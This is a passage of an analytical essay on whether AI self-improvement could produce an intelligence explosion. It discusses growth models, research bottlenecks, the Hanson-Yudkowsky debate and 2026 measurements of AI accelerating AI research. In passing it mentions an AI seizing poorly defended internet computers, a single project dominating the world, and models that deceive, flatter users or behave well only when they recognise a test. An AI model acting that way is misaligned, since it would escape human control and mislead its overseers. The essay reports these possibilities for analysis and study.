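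The difference between the ends of the range is large, but it appears only gradually. Suppose AI has just automated all AI research and software quality doubles in the first month. With *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. A fizzle could therefore seem extraordinarily fast in its first year. With *r* = 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

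Under this formula, a software explosion could last twenty years if *r* were only just above the threshold. Eth and Davidson estimated that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months. If the first doubling after full automation took that long, the formula would reach infinity in under three years with an *r* of 1.4, and in about nineteen years with an *r* of about 1.04. But at 1.04 the doublings shorten so slowly that software would have to become more than 10²⁰ times as efficient on the same hardware before a doubling took less than a month. Physical limits would almost certainly stop the improvement before then. Barely increasing returns in software are therefore unlikely to produce a twenty-year transition with a sudden end. A more likely cause is a long period in which people, factories or experiments hold the process back, followed by a shorter one in which they don't.

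The estimates of *r* depend on weak data. Ho and Whitfill (2025) made new estimates for Epoch AI in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, and again got central values above 1 with ranges that extended below 1. They measured effort in language modelling by counting papers on the subject, which misses help from other fields. For example, language models use "residual connections", which let information skip layers of a network and owe much to work on image recognition. The data on output were no better, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress and had to assume it was constant.

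The historical data also come from years in which computing power and software improved together, so their effects are hard to separate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. It brings large gains at high levels of computing power but fairly small ones at low levels. If many improvements are like that, part of what looks like progress in software came from increased computing power, and *r* would fall once computing power stopped growing.

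Economists also tested the formula on economies growing by a few percent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range. The formula sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. With infinitely many excellent researchers, it gives infinite progress in five minutes, although someone would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. It also treats improving AIs as equivalent to adding more of them. But as Ho and Whitfill remark, infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that often wrote nonsense, would probably have little effect on the world.

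Davidson and Houlden's 2025 follow-up for Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, needed still more inputs because it also tried to estimate the size of the explosion. They gave about a 60 percent chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. One reader objected that half the inputs to a key part of the calculation were guesses by five laboratory employees, and worried that the formal presentation would make the results look better founded than they were. The criticism seems right, and the study is most useful for showing which assumptions lead to which results. Even a decade of progress in a year, its more dramatic outcome, is much slower than Vinge's hundred hours.

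### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, tried to fix the problem of treating better AI as more AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency, the amount of research an AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform, from capability, the share of research tasks it can perform at all. The paper assumes that research needs many kinds of task that only partly substitute for one another. The older model implied that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than the field's leading scientist, which Tadepalli thought implausible.

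Under this assumption, an explosion depends on whether the returns to efficiency and the returns to capability both exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of computers is spread over more and more tasks, leaving less computing power for each.

Tadepalli's central estimate was 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49 percent of his simulations, which leaves it almost entirely uncertain whether one would happen. People most need to learn how fast efficiency is improving. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved slowest and in 85 percent of the fifth where it improved fastest, and existing measurements of that progress differ by a factor of about ten.

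In a slightly earlier paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked how much each gain in AI capability raises the productivity of AI research. On their rough calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration, without more staff or computers, if a one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of capabilities made research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the current figure at about 9 percent, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and thought it was rising. On these figures, gains in AI already speed up AI research, but not yet enough to reach the threshold.

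Their models also show that the feedback loop Good described is not enough for an intelligence explosion, because the loop exists even when progress is slowing down. For an explosion, a 1 percent improvement in the algorithms has to make further improvements arrive more than 1 percent faster, after allowing for their greater difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues add that the strength of the loop can change, so AI progress might accelerate for some years and then stop accelerating. AI might also improve quickly at the narrow work of making AI more efficient while its usefulness elsewhere rises slowly, in which case the transition could look explosive inside a laboratory but gradual outside it.

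### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a step that cannot be sped up and so limits the speed of the whole. Suppose a project would take people twenty years and a tenth of it can't go any faster. If machines do the rest ten times as fast, the project takes 3.8 years. At a hundred times as fast, it takes about 2.2 years, and it can never take less than two years, however fast the rest becomes. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Kaehler's successive test cycles are a bottleneck of this kind.

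A bottleneck can make a transition last twenty years despite extremely fast AI only if the steps that can't be sped up add up to about twenty years. That would be the case if the whole transition took two centuries of work at human speed and a tenth of it couldn't be sped up, but not if it took twenty years of work, nearly all of it programming that AI could speed up.

Amdahl's law assumes that no other work can replace the slow step. Tadepalli's model allows some substitution, and a small change in how much is assumed can greatly change the predicted speed of research. If AI can do half of all research tasks, perfectly and in unlimited quantity, research can go at most twice as fast under Amdahl's law and nearly six times as fast under Tadepalli's central assumption about substitution. If AI can do nine-tenths, the limits are ten times and about 370 times.

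Bottlenecks can also make the end of a transition more sudden. While people still have to do the last tenth of the research, improvements in the other nine-tenths bring little extra progress, and spare AI labour accumulates. Once AI can do the last tenth, all of that labour becomes useful at once. A long bottleneck is therefore weak evidence that later progress will be gradual.

#### Computing power for experiments

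The most disputed bottleneck is the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from leading AI laboratories to estimate whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. In the paper's main model it can, which would leave room for a software explosion. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, thinking and experiments can hardly replace each other, so more thinking alone might achieve little. The data on computing power and wages were limited, and the opposite results came from a single change in what counted as an experiment.

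Ho and Whitfill took a middle case, attributing about two-thirds of research input to computing power and one-third to people, based on OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers after 2022. The resulting *r* is about 0.96 when both inputs grow. If computing power stops growing, only the input from people can still increase, so they cut *r* to a third of its value. The same correction puts all their other estimates below 1.

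Eth and Davidson had anticipated this objection and listed ways around it. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. A large AI workforce could catch mistakes before an experiment starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the result is clear. Training a new model can take months, but if training becomes thirty times more efficient, developers might use part of the gain to make the model ten times larger and the rest to finish in a third of the time.

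These replies show that a shortage of computing power need not stop progress, but nobody has shown that *r* would stay above 1. That depends on whether the ideas that matter at the largest scale also show up in small tests. The transformer's advantage largely did not. Ho and Whitfill proposed experiments to find out, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. Some of these experiments would cost as much as training a leading model.

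Tadepalli's model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the power needed for their experiments or for training new models. His 49 percent is therefore the chance that AI labour could drive an explosion if the need for computing power to run experiments did not prevent one. Including that need would presumably lower the estimate.

#### Factories, investment and delays

Outside software, the feedback loop also depends on factories and power stations. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a computer model of the world economy, includes this longer loop. Investment buys chips and research, which increase the computing power available to AI. AI then takes over more of the economy's tasks, the economy grows, and investment rises. Expanding the chip supply becomes more expensive the faster it happens, and physical constraints such as waste heat limit the total supply.

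Changing one number in *GATE*, the "FLOP gap", can make the transition abrupt or gradual. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation.) The gap is how much computing power must grow between the point where AI starts to take over tasks and the point where it can do all of them. If effective computing power tripled every year, for example, AI would cross a thousandfold gap in a little over six years and a ten-billionfold gap in about twenty-one. Nobody knows how large the real gap is, so we can't use the model to predict which transition will happen.

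*GATE* also leaves out the effect of AI on research outside AI itself, partly because including it would often have led to hyperbolic growth, which the model's solution method couldn't handle. *GATE* warns that this might make its results too conservative. It also represents computing power by a single quantity, which ignores that some steps have to happen in sequence and don't speed up with more hardware. These two omissions bias the results in opposite directions. A gradual curve from *GATE* is still poor evidence against a sudden rise at the end, because the model excludes one of the main ways such a rise could happen.

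The size of an improvement matters, and so does the delay before it becomes useful. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a loop that includes everything needed to generate, evaluate, train and deploy a new system. In this model, an improvement speeds up research only after it has passed through the whole loop. This delay acts much like the minimum doubling time in the hyperbolic example. If each generation of AI doubled capability but needed a new generation of chip factories that took two years to build, the result over twenty years would be the steady curve that ends at 1,024. Computing hardware may have higher returns to research than software, but its loop is much slower.

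*From AGI to ASI* (2026), which considers how AI might move from human-level ability to superintelligence, also leaves the outcome open. Improvement without human help might become hyperbolic, or it might fizzle out because developers can't expand their methods of judging results quickly enough. Work that involves physical objects, such as making better chips, also "cannot be sped up arbitrarily". A twenty-year transition is most plausible if AI keeps needing such work to improve.

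### A slow phase before a fast one

Some early advocates of a hard takeoff expected a long period of change before it. In his 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, Yudkowsky divided the singularity into two stages. In the first, the Horizon, minds somewhat better than human ones begin "complicating history". Progress accelerates and social arrangements break down, and this stage can last a generation. In the second, the Transcend, a program that can rewrite itself does so repeatedly, in a software loop that might take a fraction of a second.

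Yudkowsky thought that positive feedback defined both stages. In the Horizon, better minds build better tools, which in turn produce better minds, in a "slow two-step loop of technology and intelligence". In the Transcend, the program improves itself directly. The Horizon corresponds to *GATE*'s loop, which runs through the whole economy, and the Transcend to a loop confined to software on existing computers. A generation is twenty to thirty years, so a twenty-year transition could consist almost entirely of Yudkowsky's first stage.

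He gave no calculation for either duration, and the fraction of a second is hard to defend, because a program would have to find, test and adopt a very large number of improvements without running any experiment that takes noticeable time. But the general shape doesn't depend on that figure. In the research model, the second stage begins when *R* stops depending on the number of human researchers and starts to grow with *S*. If *r* is above 1 at that moment, progress accelerates after a long period at human pace. If *r* is below 1, there may be a burst of progress but no runaway second stage.

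Yudkowsky's numerical illustration from that period depends heavily on the assumption of constant difficulty. If computers as intelligent as people take two years to double the speed of computers, the faster machines need one year to do it again, then six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. Hanson replied that the number of people designing computer hardware had grown without a matching fall in the doubling time. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only to illustrate positive feedback. The illustration has the same form as the hyperbola at the start of this section, and both require evidence that improvements don't become harder too quickly.

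### Growth has accelerated before

Hanson doubted Vinge's argument but did not think growth rates were fixed. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued about self-improving AI in a long series of blog posts, which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected. Hanson began with groups of tools that people use to improve other tools in the same group. Occasionally such a group improves very quickly, in what he called a storm. Most storms soon end, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

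Hanson called the long periods of fairly steady growth between these changes "growth modes". He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, about every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years under industry, which is somewhat faster than today. Growth became nearly 300 times faster with the change to farming and 60 times faster with the change to industry. Another change on that scale would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

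The two past jumps are good evidence that economic growth can accelerate enormously after a long period with no apparent acceleration. They are much weaker evidence about the next change, because two jumps are too few to establish a pattern and the figures for prehistory are rough. Hanson himself had pointed out in 1998 that if growth speeds up as the world economy gets larger, it has been doing so for millennia, which gives no reason to expect anything faster than the historical trend.

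Farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took more than a century, but both periods were short compared with the doubling times that came before them. A twenty-year AI transition would be longer than the industrial economy's fifteen-year doubling time, so it would be more gradual than the other two relative to the pace people were used to. Most adults would still live through all of it.

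### Whether one project could pull ahead

The two men disagreed most about whether a single project could get far enough ahead of the rest of the world to take over. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that planned to improve a set of tools in secret, using each version to build the next, until it could dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

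The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals. The team understood earlier than almost anyone what computers could do, and it had a tight loop of self-improvement. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

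Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop had been too weak. The mouse made Engelbart's programmers more productive without making them more intelligent. Yudkowsky put most weight on "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for producing more. He thought that this, and the way early gains make later ones easier, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AI would have a greater cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

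The Engelbart case supports Hanson's view of tools that people operate, since Engelbart's laboratory had excellent tools years ahead of their time but gained no lasting lead from them. It is weaker evidence about AI that does the research itself, because people did all of the laboratory's research. How much AI changes the comparison depends partly on *r* and partly on whether the insights must still come from a large outside community.

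Hanson also said that leaders gain less when information leaks and competitors can copy them, when everyone uses common standards, and when firms need supplies from one another. He thought that farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than the earliest changes in the history of life mainly because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky answered that some advantages are hard to share. For example, an AI that took over poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs.

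Twenty years would give competitors time to copy one another, but on a hyperbolic curve a fixed delay leaves them further and further behind. Suppose two projects both follow the curve at the start of this section, one six months behind the other. In its tenth year, the leader is about 5 percent ahead. With a year left it is 50 percent ahead, with a month left it is seven times as capable, and with two weeks left fourteen times. If both doubled every two years instead, a six-month lead would be worth 19 percent throughout. Competitors can stay close to the leader on the hyperbolic curve only if the time they need to copy it shrinks as fast as the doubling time.

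## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

AI developers and outside evaluators have begun to measure the feedback loop that the growth models describe. Their results bear on three claims that people often conflate: AI helps researchers, AI progress is accelerating, and the acceleration is self-reinforcing. Each could be true without the next. A better programming tool can help researchers without speeding up progress if their problems get harder at the same rate, and a company can speed up by buying more computers, without help from its own products. The data published by early December 2026 strongly support the claim that AI helps researchers and support the claim of acceleration fairly well, but they don't settle whether the acceleration is self-reinforcing.

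### The pretraining-loss record

The steepest acceleration is in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code held out of their training data.

Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To calculate it, a tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages the results (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69. According to overfeed.news'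 *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a later model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 37, 40 and 47 percent for a typical correct token.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, plotted the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models by date and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model.

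The multiple depends heavily on the period when loss fell slowly. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, loss fell by 0.08, more than a rate of 0.022 a year would produce in three years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, was little better on this measure. Because the multiple is calculated by dividing by this nearly flat slope, small changes in the slope change the result a lot. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later put the speed-up at roughly four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

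Part of the flat stretch may come from how OpenAI took the measurements. The company changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one cuts the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and the figures would understate real progress. Don't Worry About the Vase mentioned a concern that OpenAI might not have corrected for this, and a broader worry from the philosopher Toby Ord that the shape of the curve was an artefact. The test sample was also small and came entirely from a codebase. If OpenAI put more code into the training data of its later models, their loss on code would fall faster than their general ability rose.

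The bend could also come from delayed human work. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong contributor gw (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once it solved its pretraining problems, the company could also have caught up on computing power. gw wasn't certain this had happened but considered it the leading explanation. A backlog of human work would eventually run out, whereas a strong feedback loop would keep loss falling quickly. About nine months of data since the bend is too little to tell the two apart.

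On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published the loss curve of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reported METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels are not directly comparable.

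Two broader measures of ability, METR's own index and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, show no such break in early 2026. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use a long written-out answer, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. Kaplan likewise wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had brought big gains in capability with almost no change in loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured this for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Among models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch index still rose 52 percent as fast as the open-weight frontier (95 percent interval 35 to 75), so about half of the progress in those models came from something other than better prediction.

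Pachocki described AI-driven pretraining research as a future possibility, writing that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could "conceivably" come as soon as 2027. The 2026 bend is good evidence that pretraining at one company sped up, but weak evidence that AI caused the speedup.

### Choosing experiments and judging proposals

If computing power for experiments is the bottleneck in AI research, AI's ability to choose experiments well matters a great deal. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. The human standard for comparison was the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 experts. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as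 efficient with experimental computing power, needing about 43 percent as much for the same result.

That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, models would have matched the best human attempts less than four months before Opus 5.5 reached its score. On these tasks, each further doubling would have much the same effect as doubling the supply of computers for experiments, so the result weakens the argument that a fixed supply of computers must stop a software explosion.

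Eight tasks are a small sample, and they may not resemble the most expensive research. In an April note on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, METR (2026) warned that training a model with 124 million parameters is probably very different from training one with more than 100 billion. Outside observers of the contest also see only the ideas that worked, and an AI agent may have taken its winning idea from published code.

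AI models did much worse when they had to judge research proposals without running anything. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. Random guessing would score 60 percent or more on 92 pairs about once in twenty-five tries, and the best of several random guessers would do so more often. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

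*TasteVal* let the model run an experiment and see the result before choosing the next one, while *TASTE* required it to predict what experts would think of a plan. The experts' labels are an imperfect standard, since humans match them only about three-quarters of the time, and a model could be right when it disagrees with them. But nobody has shown that this happens, and the newer models' scores show no sign of the rapid improvement that Jaffe and Sherburn found. Until that changes, people will have good reason to keep choosing which questions to work on, even if AI answers many of them.

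AI agents can make substantial progress on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, once someone has chosen the question. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) used AI agents as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

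Each of those failures was measurable, so the agents could try a method, check the score and try again. Alignment researchers worry most about failures that nobody can yet measure, such as a model that behaves well only because it has recognized a test. The agents' success is strong evidence that AI can do useful research on a well-defined problem, but much weaker evidence that it can define a problem itself.

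### Time horizons and developer trials

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes successfully half the time. A task's length is how long skilled people need to do it, and most of the tasks are in software. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the early-2026 update, reports a doubling about every 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that require a month of full-time work would take a little over four years at the older rate and about two at the newer one.

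This acceleration began before AI could do much research. Epoch AI dated a 90 percent speed-up in its capabilities index to April 2024 and a 40 percent speed-up in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Both speed-ups roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and with developers' growing use of reinforcement learning. People invented those methods. A second analysis by Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, based on a test that gives a model no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. One possible reason is that developers had not trained their models for such conditions. Measured progress can evidently speed up because people found a better method, and it may speed up mainly on the kinds of task that developers train models to do.

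Passing a test is also easier than producing usable work. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed a popular coding benchmark's automatic checks. Measuring a one-month horizon is also difficult in practice, because evaluators need tasks that take people a month and have to find someone to do them. In November 2026, METR said that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

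Randomized trials come closer to measuring whether AI helps. METR's 2025 trial randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 real tasks done by 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. In a February progress report, METR (2026) said that newer models appeared to speed developers up materially, but that the trial method had become unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they would have hated to do by hand. Their reluctance suggests that the tools had become useful, but it also kept many of the tasks AI would have helped with most out of the trial.

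The developers misjudged their own speed, which is a good reason to distrust surveys. In a July paper, METR (2026) cited self-reported productivity gains of about four times at Anthropic and about two times in its own research, with caveats about both. Four of 18 people surveyed at Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. In a review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no".

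Output figures have a different weakness, because more code does not necessarily mean more discovery. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a METR note, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise still implies that coding agents more than doubled what individual researchers could do. Research output would double even if it rose only with the cube root of the amount of code. A doubling is plausible, but the estimate depends on an assumed relationship between code and research. Together, the trials, surveys and output figures leave little doubt that recent AI helps researchers, but the size of the effect is still quite uncertain.

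### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

Mathematics offers the clearest case of AI speeding up discovery. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong contributor djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had recently been resolved. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. That rate was more than sixty times the average of the previous three decades. The earlier record for a whole year was four.

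djbinder found no evidence that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which can be found by searching through many cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

Computer-checked proof removes most of the delay that Kaehler considered unavoidable. A mathematician, or an AI, writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows logically from the earlier ones. The check needs no laboratory or expert opinion, and it usually takes minutes or hours. In the formula for test cycles, *p*, the time for building and testing, falls almost to zero, so designers who think a thousand times faster finish about a thousand times sooner. Thousands of attempts can run at once, and the checker rejects the invalid ones. Developers can also use the results to train a model,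 which can learn from each attempt that passes.

Checking proofs used to be slow. Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998. After years of work, the referees said only that they were 99 percent certain it was correct. Hales then started a project to write the proof in formal languages, which took until 2014. AI can now do most of that translation. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because a program can correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem. But reading a statement takes far less time than reading a long proof, and the next attempt doesn't have to wait for this check.

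The mathematical results also arrived suddenly compared with the change in pretraining loss. The loss fell from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76, the level at which the breakthroughs began, and this raised the probability of a typical correct token by only about seven percentage points. Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. This bears on the third feature of singularity dynamics, because people could watch the loss fall steadily and still not foresee which capabilities would follow.

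The wave of proofs shows how quickly AI can advance a field when testing takes almost no time or money, but it is not a feedback loop, because a theorem rarely makes the next AI model better. AI research falls between mathematics and the fields that need physical tests, because a small experiment may take minutes but a full training run can take months.

### Does the acceleration feed itself?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct study of the feedback loop. Evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on tests, staffing, computing power and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had risen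 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) showed that the same points also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had ruled out a jump alone, but part of the apparent acceleration may still have come from one unusually successful step.

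METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Anthropic used its right to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 percent estimate.

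Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputed the figure. Growth in the computing power for experiments is separate from growth in the power for training, and a company whose researchers get more done has a strong incentive to buy more of it. Tadepalli used a formula in which

software progress = constant × (labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company doubles its research computers to match, the rate of progress doubles. The extra labour alone would have raised it by only 46 percent. Tadepalli concluded that AI itself accounted for less than half of the acceleration. Even if AI prompted the company to buy the extra computers, that part of the feedback loop depends on money, chips and power supplies, so it can't run as fast as the software part.

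A single doubling of the pace could also be either a one-time step up or the start of a runaway. A singularity would require further doublings at shorter and shorter intervals. Epoch AI dated the previous near-doubling to April 2024, and Anthropic's came about eighteen months later. Those two doublings give only one interval, which can't show whether the intervals are shrinking, and they have different causes and come from different sets of models.

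Outsiders would need more detailed figures to tell whether each 1 percent gain makes later gains arrive more than 1 percent faster, as a self-sustaining acceleration requires. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considered whether the available estimates are too high because some improvements, like the transformer, help mainly in large training runs. Davidson thought the error was probably small if companies measure their progress every few months, because the size of their training runs changes little in that time. But Davidson was guessing about what companies do in private, and asked them to publish the measurements.

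## Measurements of testing, adoption and economic effect

Even if AI research accelerates inside a few companies, its results may spread slowly outside them. Someone has to test each new idea, pay for it, build it and persuade other people to use it. If those steps take years no matter how good the idea is, superintelligence could arrive quickly and still take decades to transform the world. Scientists, programmers and businesses have now used capable AI long enough to show where some of these delays occur.

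### More's surge

In a 1998 comment on Vinge's concept of the singularity, the philosopher Max More doubted that human-level AI would lead quickly and almost automatically to superintelligence. He doubted even more that everything would change within hours, days or at most a few weeks once greater-than-human intelligence existed.

Max More pointed out that a human-level mind running very fast would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. A far more intelligent one would need a lot of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of which would be slower. It would work mostly at its partners' pace, though it would speed up the whole economy a little. Physical changes would take time unless advanced robots or nanotechnology came first. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with continuous effects on the world even if superintelligence appeared suddenly.

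Kaehler had argued that a design needs many rounds of testing. More argued that further delays begin once the design works. His evidence was that businesses used office computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganize their work around the machines. Another commenter, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, made a similar point mathematically. He noted that adding a term for resistance can keep a formula finite when it would otherwise reach infinity, and he thought the real world always contains such resistance.

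More's argument works best for a single superintelligence surrounded by people. He accepted that large numbers of superintelligences would speed things up more, but he thought people and machines would most likely become more closely integrated, which would keep people involved in most of the work. If AI systems could instead staff whole companies, many of the partners they had to wait for would be other AI systems.

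Finney, the programmer who had answered Hanson on processor speeds, suggested in the same discussion that economic growth might stop being a good measure of progress. Laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them. He imagined a "social shear" in which some people pushed ahead, others hung back and others tried to hold society together, and he said such strain often ends catastrophically. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than people could implement, and that the rate at which society absorbed change had long limited growth.

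Hanson's reply supports More because it implies that slow absorption is normal. It also supports Finney's doubt about growth statistics. If the speed of absorption determines growth, an economy growing at 3 percent a year looks much the same whether its laboratories hold a few unused ideas or a huge number. Superhuman intelligence could be driving research, and each gain could be shortening the wait for the next, for some time before either was visible in economic output.

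### How factories adopted electricity

Factory electrification is the standard example of a slow economic response to a major invention. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) reports that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical drive in American factories in 1899. Their share reached about half around 1920. The big improvement in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, some forty years after the power station opened.

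Most of the delay came from the factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from it to each machine. Builders stacked the floors and crowded the machines together to keep the shafts short. At first, many owners just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Engineers could then arrange the machines in the order the work required, in a lighter single-storey building, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new factory, and an owner whose old factory still ran well had little reason to build one.

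Electric motors took about two decades to go from 5% of factory power to half. Twenty years would therefore be a normal pace for businesses to reorganize around a new technology like AI, but a slow pace for the technology itself to improve.

The comparison with AI is weaker in two respects. Many uses of AI run on computers that businesses already own, so businesses don't have to wait for a building to wear out before adopting them. An AI system might also plan the reorganization and do some of the new work, which an electric motor could not. People would still have to agree to changes in jobs, contracts and regulations. Such changes took time in the electric age too, and better planning might not speed them up.

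### The case for AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), is the best-known recent argument that AI will follow this pattern. They use "normal" to mean that AI will transform society gradually, over decades, through people's decisions. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

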